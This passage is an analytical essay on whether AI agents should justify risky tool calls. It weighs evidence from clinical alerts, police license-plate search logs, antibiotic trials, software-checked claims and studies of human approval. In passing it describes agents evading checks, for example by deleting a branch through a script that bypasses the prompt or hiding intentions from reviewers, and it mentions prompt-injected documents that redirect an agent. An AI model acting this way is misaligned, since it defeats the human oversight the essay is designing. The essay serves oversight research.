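These treatments are suggestions, and the right one depends on the setting. For example, deleting a branch matters less if the server keeps deleted branches for 90 days, so a team can sometimes make an action reversible and stop requiring a justification for it.

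The last check is whether any answer could change the decision. Before adding the field, the designer can write down one believable answer that would lead the reviewer to allow the action and one that would lead to a refusal. If no believable answer would lead to a refusal, the field can't affect the decision. If software can look up the answer, as in Leuven, it should do so. For login-retry, software can check whether someone merged the branch, but it can't check why the agent thinks the user meant the server's copy as well as the local one, so that is worth asking the agent.

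A rough calculation helps with borderline cases. Reading a reason is worthwhile when

$$p \times h > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that reading it changes the decision for the better, $h$ is the harm this avoids, measured in hours of repair work, and $c$ is the time it takes to read. In the snapshot, the reviewer denied about one request in 103. If $p$ were that high and each reason took ten seconds, reading would pay off whenever a bad action would cost more than about 17 minutes to repair. The true $p$ is probably lower, because the reviewer could have denied some of the seven from the command alone. For an action where a reason changes one decision in 10,000, the harm would have to exceed 28 hours.

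The reading time also understates the cost, since every entry may leave the reviewer less attentive to the next. Turan modeled this by assuming that a reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls once the number of reviews passes some capacity:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onward. Sending this reviewer all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions reduced that share to 42%, the lowest for that capacity.

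This result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, and Turan points out that it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer never rests, and two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. The 64% figure therefore doesn't indicate how much a real team should review. The simulation shows that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, asking them about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer.

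Teams need to revisit which actions require a justification, because the same few rules tend to cause most of the unnecessary requests. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One interrupted physicians who opened a medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another surged in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking, although nobody had changed the alert. Teams can check for this by counting justification requests by type and looking at the ten most common.

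A high approval rate is a reason to examine a type of request, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes the same point about overridden alerts, since an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified decision. Some requests also exist to satisfy a rule. At Mayo, four of the eight most overridden alerts with steady numbers existed for regulatory reasons. If an auditor requires a written reason for every database change, the agent can write it to the log without interrupting anyone.

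### The case for asking everywhere

The best argument for requiring a reason with every action is that an investigator can't know in advance which action will matter. An agent might read a file of passwords inside the sandbox, which needs no approval, and use one of them an hour later. The investigator would then most want to know why the agent opened the file, but under the procedure above it wouldn't have recorded a reason. Trębacz and colleagues concede that a model hiding its intentions may act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees. Asking the agent afterward is a poor substitute, since models often give false accounts of what influenced them.

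A team can keep a full log without requiring reasons. OpenAI's software saves transcripts of automatically reviewed sessions by default. A log of the user's messages, the commands and their results would show the investigator that the agent opened the password file, what it had read just before, and where it used the password. This evidence doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge. Hospitals already record far more alerts than they show. Of Mayo's 51 million alert events in six months, 92.7% came from alerts that stayed passive or never appeared on a screen.

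A log without reasons may not show how the agent understood its instructions. But an agent usually settles on an interpretation once and then acts on it many times. Stating its interpretation at the start of the task, and again whenever the plan changes, would record most of that understanding in a few entries instead of thousands.

A team could also collect a reason for every call and show the reviewer only the 720. That protects the reviewer's attention, but a long run of routine entries may lead the agent to write the important ones the same way. Nobody appears to have tested this, so for now it seems safer to leave the field out of routine calls.

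Spot checks also can't make up for a bad boundary. Suppose a team spends 50 minutes reading 300 randomly chosen actions from inside the sandbox and finds none that a reviewer should have stopped. It can then be about 95% confident that such actions make up less than 1% of the total. But that could still be as many as 93 or so of the 9,280 actions, far more than the seven that the reviewer denied. Spot checks can reveal common problems inside the boundary, but to protect against rare ones, the team has to limit what the agent can do there.

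## Choosing what the field asks for

After a team decides which actions need a justification, it has to decide what the agent should put in the field. The agent can write free text, choose from a menu, or make typed claims. Typed claims are statements in a fixed format, such as a record limit, that software can check against known facts. In hospitals, menu wording seemed to determine what the boilerplate looked like, but that evidence comes from comparing different hospitals. A company that runs a license plate database for American police provides a closer comparison because it moved the same users from free text to a menu.

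### From free text to a menu in police searches

Flock Safety has installed more than 120,000 AI-enabled cameras across the US since 2017, and they record 20 billion license plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An officer can enter a plate number and see where the car has been, often on cameras belonging to thousands of other agencies. Until about the end of 2025, officers typed their reason for a search into an open text box.

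Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025) gives figures from Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on a nationwide audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. In about 14.5% of them, or roughly 1.65 million, the only reason given was "investigation". Another 22,743 had only dots. Software could easily reject the dots, but "investigation" was about 70 times as common.

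Maass points out that nobody who reads "investigation" can tell whether the officer was stalking a former partner. The worry is realistic, since dozens of officers have recently faced arrest, dismissal or other discipline for using the system for personal reasons, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's critique *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*.

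A search with a vague entry may still be proper. At the sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, staff entered "investigation" or a variant of it more than 6,700 times in 19 months, and the letter "f" 806 times. A spokesman told Wisconsin Examiner that the unexplained terms belonged to real investigations and that deputies have to document their searches in their reports. That may be true, but the case number column was blank in the data the department released, so an outsider couldn't match a search to a report.

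Reading the entries seems to matter more than requiring them. The sheriff's department said it had audited its own searches and never disciplined or retrained anyone over them. At the city police department, one officer had entered only a period as the reason for nearly 400 searches. The department gave the officer extra training only after the journalists asked about the searches.

Free text can also be very informative. EFF analyzed millions of searches and found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 to check whether pupils lived in the district, which was over half of the department's searches between January 2025 and March 2026. Officers at 26 agencies had used the cameras over noise complaints. EFF could find these uses because officers had described them in their own words, which the designer of a menu of crimes would not have thought to include.

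The agencies' responses suggest why such entries might become rarer. After EFF asked about school residency searches, a police department in Ohio said it would change how officers document them. A police chief in North Carolina blamed an investigator's poor choice of words for an entry that read "Employment Background." Both departments may have wanted only better documentation, but an officer could also conclude that it is safer to type "investigation."

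Flock first tried screening the free text. In June 2025, it introduced a tool to block searches for forbidden purposes, such as abortion cases in states that prohibit sharing that data. According to the ACLU, officers soon found they could get a search approved by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe". Such a filter catches only people who state a forbidden purpose openly.

Flock then added the menu. *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025), a post on Flock's blog, describes it as a required step in every search and says it makes documentation more consistent without adding friction. Flock Safety's *Policy Pulse* explains that officers choose an option before the search runs, and that the options come from the categories of NIBRS, a national crime reporting system. The company describes this choice as a declaration of what the search is for. According to Have I Been Flocked, a website that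 collects the search logs, the old text box became optional. The site also noticed that one option in Flock's screenshot of the menu wasn't a crime but "City Planning/Traffic Analysis".

Flock announced in the same post that agencies could remove the reason and the case number from the reports they release to the public. More consistent entries don't help outside reviewers if an agency removes them.

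Critics doubt that the menu made officers' reasons more accurate. The ACLU argues that it only gave police a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, whether or not the choice was accurate. Because the menu prevents officers from entering a dot or "hehehe" as the offense, a count of obvious boilerplate would fall immediately, even if every officer who used to type "investigation" now picked the top item on the list.

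The menu did make one kind of check easier, because standardized options let a reader group searches by purpose and compare the purpose with what the officer asked for. van Pelt's *Disproportionate by Default* did this with the length of the location history that officers retrieved. The Texas Department of Public Safety often chose "Traffic Infraction - Criminal Justice Purpose", and the vast majority of those searches went back more than seven days. Several went back more than 250 days, and it is hard to see why a traffic infraction would require that much history.

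A few of the old free-text entries were just as revealing, such as a "fishing violation" search that went back 33 days. In both cases, the mismatch between the reason and the search was more informative than the reason alone. But a program can't easily sort millions of free-text entries, because officers worded them differently. Neither van Pelt nor the ACLU compares menu choices with case files, so it isn't clear how many of the choices are false.

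In August 2026, Flock announced that officers would also have to enter a code from their own records system to tie each search to a case. They can override the requirement in an emergency, but the system flags the override for review (Fortune, 2026). One critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the system should have worked this way from the start and that the law should require it. The ACLU is skeptical because the code had been an optional field since July 2025 and officers had gotten around earlier requirements.

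The code is no better than a text box if the software accepts any string of characters. It helps if the software looks up the case and confirms that it exists, that it is open and that the officer is assigned to it. An officer could still attach a real case number to an unrelated plate, but that would be a specific false statement that a supervisor could check against the file.

### A written reason for each antibiotic

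The strongest evidence that requiring a reason changes what people do comes from trials on antibiotic prescribing. Viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections in adults, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describe a prompt meant to discourage this. They call it an accountable justification because the clinician has to write a reason that colleagues can see.

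When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a cold, acute bronchitis or flu, an alert appeared with a short summary of the guideline against it. To go ahead, the clinician had to check a box and type a reason, with no menu to choose from. The alert included a notice that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician typed nothing, the software would add the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician canceled the order, nothing went into the record. The alert did not appear for patients with certain other illnesses that made the guideline less likely to apply.

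The default sentence is a clever part of the design. Clinicians could leave the box empty, but their colleagues would see that they had. When software rejects a blank, people type "n/a" or "Gjgfh" instead.

The researchers expected the prompt to work in several ways. It reminded clinicians of the professional standard and exposed their decision to their peers' judgment. It also made not prescribing the easier choice, because only an antibiotic required an explanation. And people tend to regret a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act, which could make not prescribing feel safer.

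*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a small pilot that found no effect from the prompt. The pilot followed 28 clinicians at a Chicago practice for a year, and 14 of them received the prompt. It also tested monthly emails comparing clinicians with their best-performing peers and an alert that suggested other treatments. Antibiotic prescribing for the targeted illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits, but it fell in every group, including the one that received no intervention. The odds ratio for the prompt was 0.98, where 1 would mean no effect.

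The trial had too few clinicians for this result to settle much. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt might have more than halved the odds of a prescription or more than doubled them. Prescribing was also so low during the trial year that there was little left to prevent. Ten doctors at the same practice who hadn't enrolled still prescribed antibiotics at 28.6% of such visits, down from 35.3%. Persell and colleagues suspect that the participants changed mainly because they knew they were being watched, which is also how the prompt was supposed to work.

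The larger trial did find an effect. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomized whole practices, so that clinicians in different groups did not share a building. The trial followed 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. Prescribing fell in the control practices too, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group with the prompt:

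$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{prompt}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

The result was a drop of 7.0 percentage points relative to the control practices, which is a large effect for a text box. USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, a news release about the research, gives the reduction relative to the control group as 18 points. But 18 points is the total drop in the practices with the prompt, and the control practices also had a drop of about 11 points.

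The benefit mostly disappeared after the researchers switched off the prompts. Over the next year, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had received the prompt and fell from 14% to 12% in the control practices, so the gap shrank from about eight points to about two (USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*). By then, only the clinicians who had received the peer comparison emails still did significantly better than the controls (CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*). The researchers suggest that the emails' effect lasted longer because it didn't depend on a prompt in the record, and that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of the doctors' self-image.

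Prescribing was still only about 6% when the prompts ended after 18 months, which is encouraging for anyone worried about decay, but clinicians probably didn't see this prompt often. In the year before the pilot, the 14 clinicians who would later receive it prescribed antibiotics at 124 visits for the targeted illnesses, or about nine each. At that rate, each would have seen the prompt for those illnesses less than once a month. The New York clinicians in the research on alert fatigue received about 4,000 reminders a year. The trials therefore support requiring a reason for a rare, questionable action, but they provide little evidence about a field that someone fills in all day.

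Later research on required reasons is less clear. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviewed 17 studies, only two of which tested accountable justifications. The review includes a 2018 trial by Patel and colleagues, in which 96 primary care doctors were assigned to three groups. Some received a list of patients who qualified for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and had to decide whether to prescribe it and justify the decision. Prescribing rose by an estimated 4.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 13.1. When the doctors also saw how they compared with their peers, the estimate was 5.8 points and the interval excluded zero. The kidney disease trial by Samal and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the required reason, because its alert also gave advice.

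All of these trials measured what doctors ordered and were not designed to assess the quality of their reasons. A prompt could reduce prescribing even if every doctor who went ahead typed "patient request". The trials therefore support using a justification field to deter actions, but not to inform a reviewer.

But a missing reason can be a warning sign. In *Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing*, Brown, Guzman and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,298 antibiotic prescriptions that had no recent visit or diagnosis of infection. They found a reason somewhere in the record for 92%. They then asked clinicians about 160 prescriptions that had none and received answers about 62. Of those 62, 19% were for a member of the clinician's own family, and the researchers judged only 21 likely to be appropriate. In Riyadh, by contrast, most overrides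 were sound even though most had no real reason recorded. The difference may be that the Riyadh doctors were responding to many poor alerts, whereas the American clinicians had left out something they would normally write down.

### Whether an agent would be deterred

The antibiotic prompt could have worked by requiring effort, by making prescribers concerned about their reputation, or by reminding them of the guideline. These mechanisms don't apply equally well to an agent.

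The effort of writing a justification is probably its weakest influence on an agent. Wang and Groene classify accountable justifications as a change in the effort that an option requires. A busy doctor may cancel an order to avoid typing a sentence, but an agent has no such incentive. Asking for a fact that the agent has to look up would restore some of the effort.

Reputation doesn't obviously carry over. The doctor will meet the colleagues who read the record, but the agent's session will be over by then. A model might still behave more cautiously if it is told in its instructions that someone will read its reasons, because it has learned from a lot of text about people being watched. Training could strengthen this effect, but it might make the reasons more persuasive instead.

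The reminder seems the most likely to work, since a model reads the text of a prompt every time. Suppose an agent tries to delete the branch login-retry, and the software holds the command and returns a message. The message says that the branch is on a shared server, that the team deletes such branches only when the user has asked for it, and that the agent can withdraw the command or give a reason. An agent that had misunderstood the user might well withdraw it. But the reminder would have produced that effect, so the team could get it without collecting reasons.

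A team could find out by copying the design of the trials. It would randomly assign sessions to a reminder alone, a reminder with a required reason, or neither, and count the unwarranted deletions that go through in each group. Randomizing sessions is much easier than randomizing clinics, and agents in different groups can't talk to each other.

The count should cover deletions by any method. The antibiotic alert depended on the diagnosis, so a clinician could have avoided it by recording a different illness. The researchers looked for this in the pilot and found no sign of it. An agent trying to finish a task might be more likely to avoid the prompt, and could do so by deleting the same branch through a short Python program that doesn't trigger it.

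### Claims that software can check

Software can check typed claims, so they don't rely on deterrence or a reader's patience. Zhu and Wang have the agent fill in a form that covers, among other things, the operation, the data it affects, the maximum number of records, their destination and the level of risk. In their example, an agent claims that it will export at most 50 records from one collection as a download for the user. Software then compares the claims with the action and with facts on the server, including a record of what the user's request allows.

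For a numerical limit, the rule is

$$b_{\text{action}} \le b_{\text{claim}} \le b_{\text{request}}$$

where $b_{\text{action}}$ is the number of records in the actual tool call, $b_{\text{claim}}$ is the most that the agent claims it will export, and $b_{\text{request}}$ is the most that the user's request allows. The table applies the rule to some invented numbers.

| Records in the tool call | Agent's claimed limit | Limit set by the request | Result |
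|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 100 | Passes |
| 5,000 | 50 | 100 | Fails, because the call exceeds the claim |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | Fails, because the claim exceeds the request |
| 80 | 50 | 100 | Fails, although the request allows 80 |

A similar rule applies to the fields in each record. If the agent says it will export names and email addresses, the call can't include phone numbers, and the request must allow both fields.

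Software could catch both 5,000-record exports without a claim, by comparing the call directly with the request. The claim makes a difference only in the last row, where the user's request would allow the export but the agent has described it incorrectly. That could mean the agent is confused about what it is doing, or that something it read changed its plan. If a team already has reliable limits on its tools, typed claims will therefore probably catch few additional bad actions.

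Claims are more useful when an action could have many grounds and the software can't tell which one applies. An agent might delete a branch because someone merged it, because it is a duplicate, or because its owner asked. Each reason is easy to check once the agent names it. Zhu and Wang compare their approach to proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a computer-checkable proof that it is safe, though they stress that their own claims prove much less.

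An agent can't use a claim to gain permission. The software makes three separate decisions, one based on the ordinary access rules, one on the claims, and one on the controls on the action's effects. Each decision is to allow the action, send it for review or deny it, and the strictest applies. A false claim about a hard fact, such as the destination, leads to denial, while a missing claim or an understated risk leads to review. The action also goes to review if the agent reports that it is very uncertain, but reporting that it is confident has no effect. The sample export counts as high-risk, so a person would have to review it even if every claim matched. The form also has room for a sentence of free text, which doesn't affect the decision.

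Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 136 scenarios, made from eight basic tasks with 17 variations each. In 96 of them, something clearly contradicted a known fact. They compared their full set of checks with three simpler versions.

| What the software required | Contradictions allowed through, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Any free text at all | 60 |
| A properly completed form, with no check on its contents | 55 |
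| A form checked against the tool call only | 35 |
| A form checked against the tool call and the server's facts | 0 |

The same people wrote the scenarios and the rules, so the zero mainly shows that the program follows its specification, which all 136 decisions matched. The row for the unchecked form shows that replacing free text with a structured form stopped only five more contradictions, as critics of Flock's menu would predict. Most of the improvement came from comparing the answers with something the agent hadn't written.

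Live models did less well at filling in the form. Four models attempted 12 tasks twice each, and the software reached the expected decision in 71 of 96 attempts. After the models received feedback and tried again, the number fell to 66. In a separate test, the models successfully repaired forms with deliberate mistakes in 19 of 32 cases. When Zhu and Wang later reran the saved forms through a newer version of the checks, the results were slightly lower (70, 65 and 17).

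These figures mainly measure formatting and reliability. Two models were right in all 48 of their first attempts. A third, a small Nvidia model, produced a readable form in only 7 of 24, and the fourth had eight first attempts fail because of problems with the service. Newer models should have little trouble with the format. The software never allowed the action in the 64 attempts where the correct decision was to deny it. But the prompt gave the models all the relevant facts, so the test didn't measure whether an agent could find them during real work.

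After feedback, eight attempts went from right to wrong and only three from wrong to right, partly because the models had to try again even when their first form was correct. A team that sends every rejected form back to the agent should limit the number of attempts. Detailed feedback could also teach an agent which claims get an action approved.

Typed claims can reduce the number of requests a person has to read. Zhu and Wang adapted 12 attacks on a banking assistant from a public benchmark. In each attack, the agent proposed an action that belonged to a different task. The ordinary rules sent all 12 actions to a reviewer because they were high-risk, but with typed claims, the software denied them outright.

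The checks depend on facts such as the limit of 100 records. A user is more likely to write "send me the recent customers" than to specify a number, so a person or another model must turn the request into a limit. If that limit is wrong, the software will still confirm a claim that matches it. Zhu and Wang assume that these facts are correct, and they warn that a "verified" label may make reviewers too confident when the facts are wrong.

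Software checks also can't determine whether an action is a good idea. An export of 40 records can satisfy every rule and still be pointless, or go to a user who should have asked a colleague first. The checks won't detect harmful code inside a permitted tool or show why the agent acted. Zhu and Wang have tested only part of the process so far. In the tests where they connected the checks to other software, every action stopped at a draft, and there were no human reviewers.

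### Writing the reason before the action

Whatever the field asks for, a reason written after the command comes too late to change it. The probabilities show why. Let $x$ be the agent's context, $r$ the reason and $a$ the details of the action. If the reason comes first, the probability of the whole call is

$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

and if the action comes first, it is

$$P(a, r \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, a)$$

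In the top formula, the action depends on the reason. In the bottom one, the term for the action doesn't contain $r$, but the reason depends on the command, so the agent can easily write a reason that fits whatever it has already done.

Suppose an agent is about to delete the branch login-retry without having looked for a pull request. If the reason comes before the command, the agent may write "I have not confirmed that anyone merged this branch". A delete command would be odd after that, so the agent becomes more likely to write a command that checks whether the branch was merged. If the delete command comes first, the agent can still admit that it hasn't checked, but the command is already in the call. It may also be more likely to write that the branch was merged, since that is what usually follows a delete command.

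Putting the reason first has its limits. The name of the tool usually comes before its arguments, so an agent that has chosen a tool called "delete_branch" can no longer turn the call into a check. If the agent has already reasoned at length, the decision may already be in $x$, in which case the reason is a rationalization even if it comes before the command. The instruction to give a reason is also part of $x$ in both formulas, so knowing that it must explain itself could change what the agent does, wherever the field is.

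The sentences Hao and colleagues planted changed what the models wrote next, which is some indirect evidence that the order matters. As with those lists of scientists, a reason that comes first probably has the most influence when the agent could reasonably go either way.

A direct test would give agents the same branch-cleanup task with the reason before the command, after it, or not required. Some branches would contain unmerged work, and the test would measure the share of those that agents deleted. If agents deleted fewer of them only when the reason came first, writing the reason had improved the decision. If they deleted equally few with the reason in either position, and more without the field, requiring a reason was enough to improve the decision, regardless of its position. The team would need to check the raw output to confirm the order in which the model wrote the arguments.

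The antibiotic prompt asked for a reason at a different point, after the clinician had placed the order but while they could still cancel it. Software can do the same for an agent by holding a tool call until the agent either confirms it with a reason or withdraws it. This lets the agent reconsider the whole call, including its choice of tool. It also adds a step each time, so it suits the few actions that are hard to undo.

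Checking a tool call against typed claims is more useful if the agent writes the claims first. In Zhu and Wang's description, the agent writes them after the call. An agent that has just requested 80 records can then copy 80 into its claim as the limit, and the call will never exceed it. If the agent had to state a limit first, the call might exceed it, and the mismatch would be a useful warning. Even then, the same model writes both, so a misunderstanding is likely to appear in each.

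A single field can combine all three forms. For the branch deletion, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "ground": "merged",
  "pull_request": 412,
  "user_instruction": "clean up old branches",
  "why_server_copy": "The user was looking at the server's branch list when asking.",
  "command": "git push origin --delete login-retry"
}
```

The agent picks the reason for its action from a short menu, and that choice determines what the software checks. The pull request number is a claim in a fixed format, so the software can confirm that pull request 412 merged the login-retry branch into main and that nobody has added work to the branch since. If the agent reuses a sentence from the last eleven branches without checking the twelfth, the lookup will fail.

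The instruction is a quotation, so the software can confirm that the user wrote it. The software can't tell whether the agent understood it, but a reviewer will notice that the user never mentioned the server. The agent needs free text only to explain why it thinks the user meant the server's copy too. If it has no answer, it should be able to leave that part blank, and the software can then show the reviewer a sentence such as "The agent gave no reason for deleting the server's copy".

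## What human reviewers do with repeated requests

Software can warn a reviewer that the agent gave no reason for deleting the server's copy, but the warning only helps if the reviewer reads it before clicking "approve". Most of the evidence on whether people read such messages is about approval prompts as a whole, and very little is about the justification separately.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

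Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not that it was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

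Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. About 17% blocked it early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Only a small part of the failure looks like alert fatigue. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, and repetition raised that to about 95%. Keeping reviewers as fresh as they were at the start would still leave most dangerous commands approved.

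Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people. The comparison is fair if the vendor chose at random when to show the command, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose. The testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who worked fast and read little. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in each group, so the 5% could be quite imprecise. The overall 13.6% is accurate to within about two percentage points.

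The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone paid to finish a task in a test environment might approve a command they would refuse at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a product to support, since it published the result to explain why its automatic reviewer would replace manual approval by default. Its article gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. In a post with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) readily accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's other safety claims, especially those about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

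The study did not vary the reasons that came with the commands, so it can't show whether a good justification would have helped more testers notice the danger, or whether a plausible one would have reassured them.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. But most of the commands were probably safe, so the planted command is much better evidence of inattention.

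Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Users see plans less often than prompts, but that isn't the only difference. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user may well have opinions about how to do it. Users may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, but they usually reject a prompt because the command looks wrong. So the 39% doesn't prove that people would read permission prompts closely if they saw fewer of them.

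A written reason may be more likely to be read when it comes with the plan. An agent that states in its plan how it understands "clean up old branches" may get a correction before it deletes anything. However, approving the plan can't replace checking the riskiest actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

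Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that have almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If a prompt never appears, its justification can still be logged, but it can't inform anyone's approval.

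Developers describe their habits more favorably than Anthropic's test suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are different people from Anthropic's testers, and some may read as carefully as they think, but reading a command carefully doesn't guarantee understanding what it will do.

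The survey also asked about the reasoning that agents display, the closest thing in it to a justification field. Two-thirds of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning or logs, but 42.1% sometimes skip or cut short the reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it closely turned a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

About three-quarters of the reviewers said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee, who had seen an agent ask to delete the C drive, wants to know "why do you want to delete this?" and prefers to carry out the deletion personally if it is justified. This supports asking for reasons only when an action is hard to undo, since people already want reasons for those requests.

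Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Software that learns from past clicks could turn a tired reviewer's habit into a permanent permission. Having people write rules in advance isn't an easy solution either. Salerno and colleagues summarize an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action did, partly because they set most of the rules to "ask". Those decisions then came back as prompts, and participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

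*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

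A better justification could have helped with the 31 uninformative prompts, though only if the agent had detected the danger, but hardly with the 80 automatic approvals. In 68% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent that hasn't read setup.py would truthfully write "Install the project's package", which would only reassure the reviewer. These reports can't show how often prompts prevent harm, because people rarely post about harm that was prevented.

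### Screens that show the consequences

Sometimes the reviewer can't see the problem in the command. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. One of the documents contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer has to know what went into the file to catch the problem.

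*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on requests like this. The study recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
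|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact transfer and states the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". Each statement links to the events behind it. Software that tracks the source of each file's contents produces these statements, so they don't depend on the agent's account. In effect, the screen gives the reviewer what a good justification would, except for the agent's purpose.

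Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Reviewers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the short description and 39 with the full log. Arranging the same facts around the consequence reduced the number to 29, but this further reduction is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers did equally badly with the log and the consequence screen, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

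Reviewers also took longer with the better screens. At 33.2 seconds per request, a person would need 6.6 hours to review the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, compared with 3.3 hours using the short description. The earlier estimate of ten seconds per reason looks too low for a reviewer who also has to understand the history.

Reviewers also refused slightly more safe requests, which would matter more in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare. If 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about three more unsafe actions with the consequence screen than with the short description, but also block about 58 more safe ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer of both, because they wouldn't expect half the requests to be unsafe.

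For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the screen stays effective with repeated use. Its sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and 12 decisions are too few to make approval a habit. Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. When the researchers tested the tracking software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations, so in real use some unsafe actions would reach the reviewer without a warning. Hossain and colleagues want a further study with deliberately wrong summaries, because a confident but false summary could mislead reviewers more than a command shown without one.

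### How an empty reason can persuade

A justification might also do harm by making a request look considered. The best-known evidence is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked 120 people about to use a photocopier in a New York university library to let the experimenter go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favor was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

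| Reason given | Agreed to a small favor | Agreed to a large favor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
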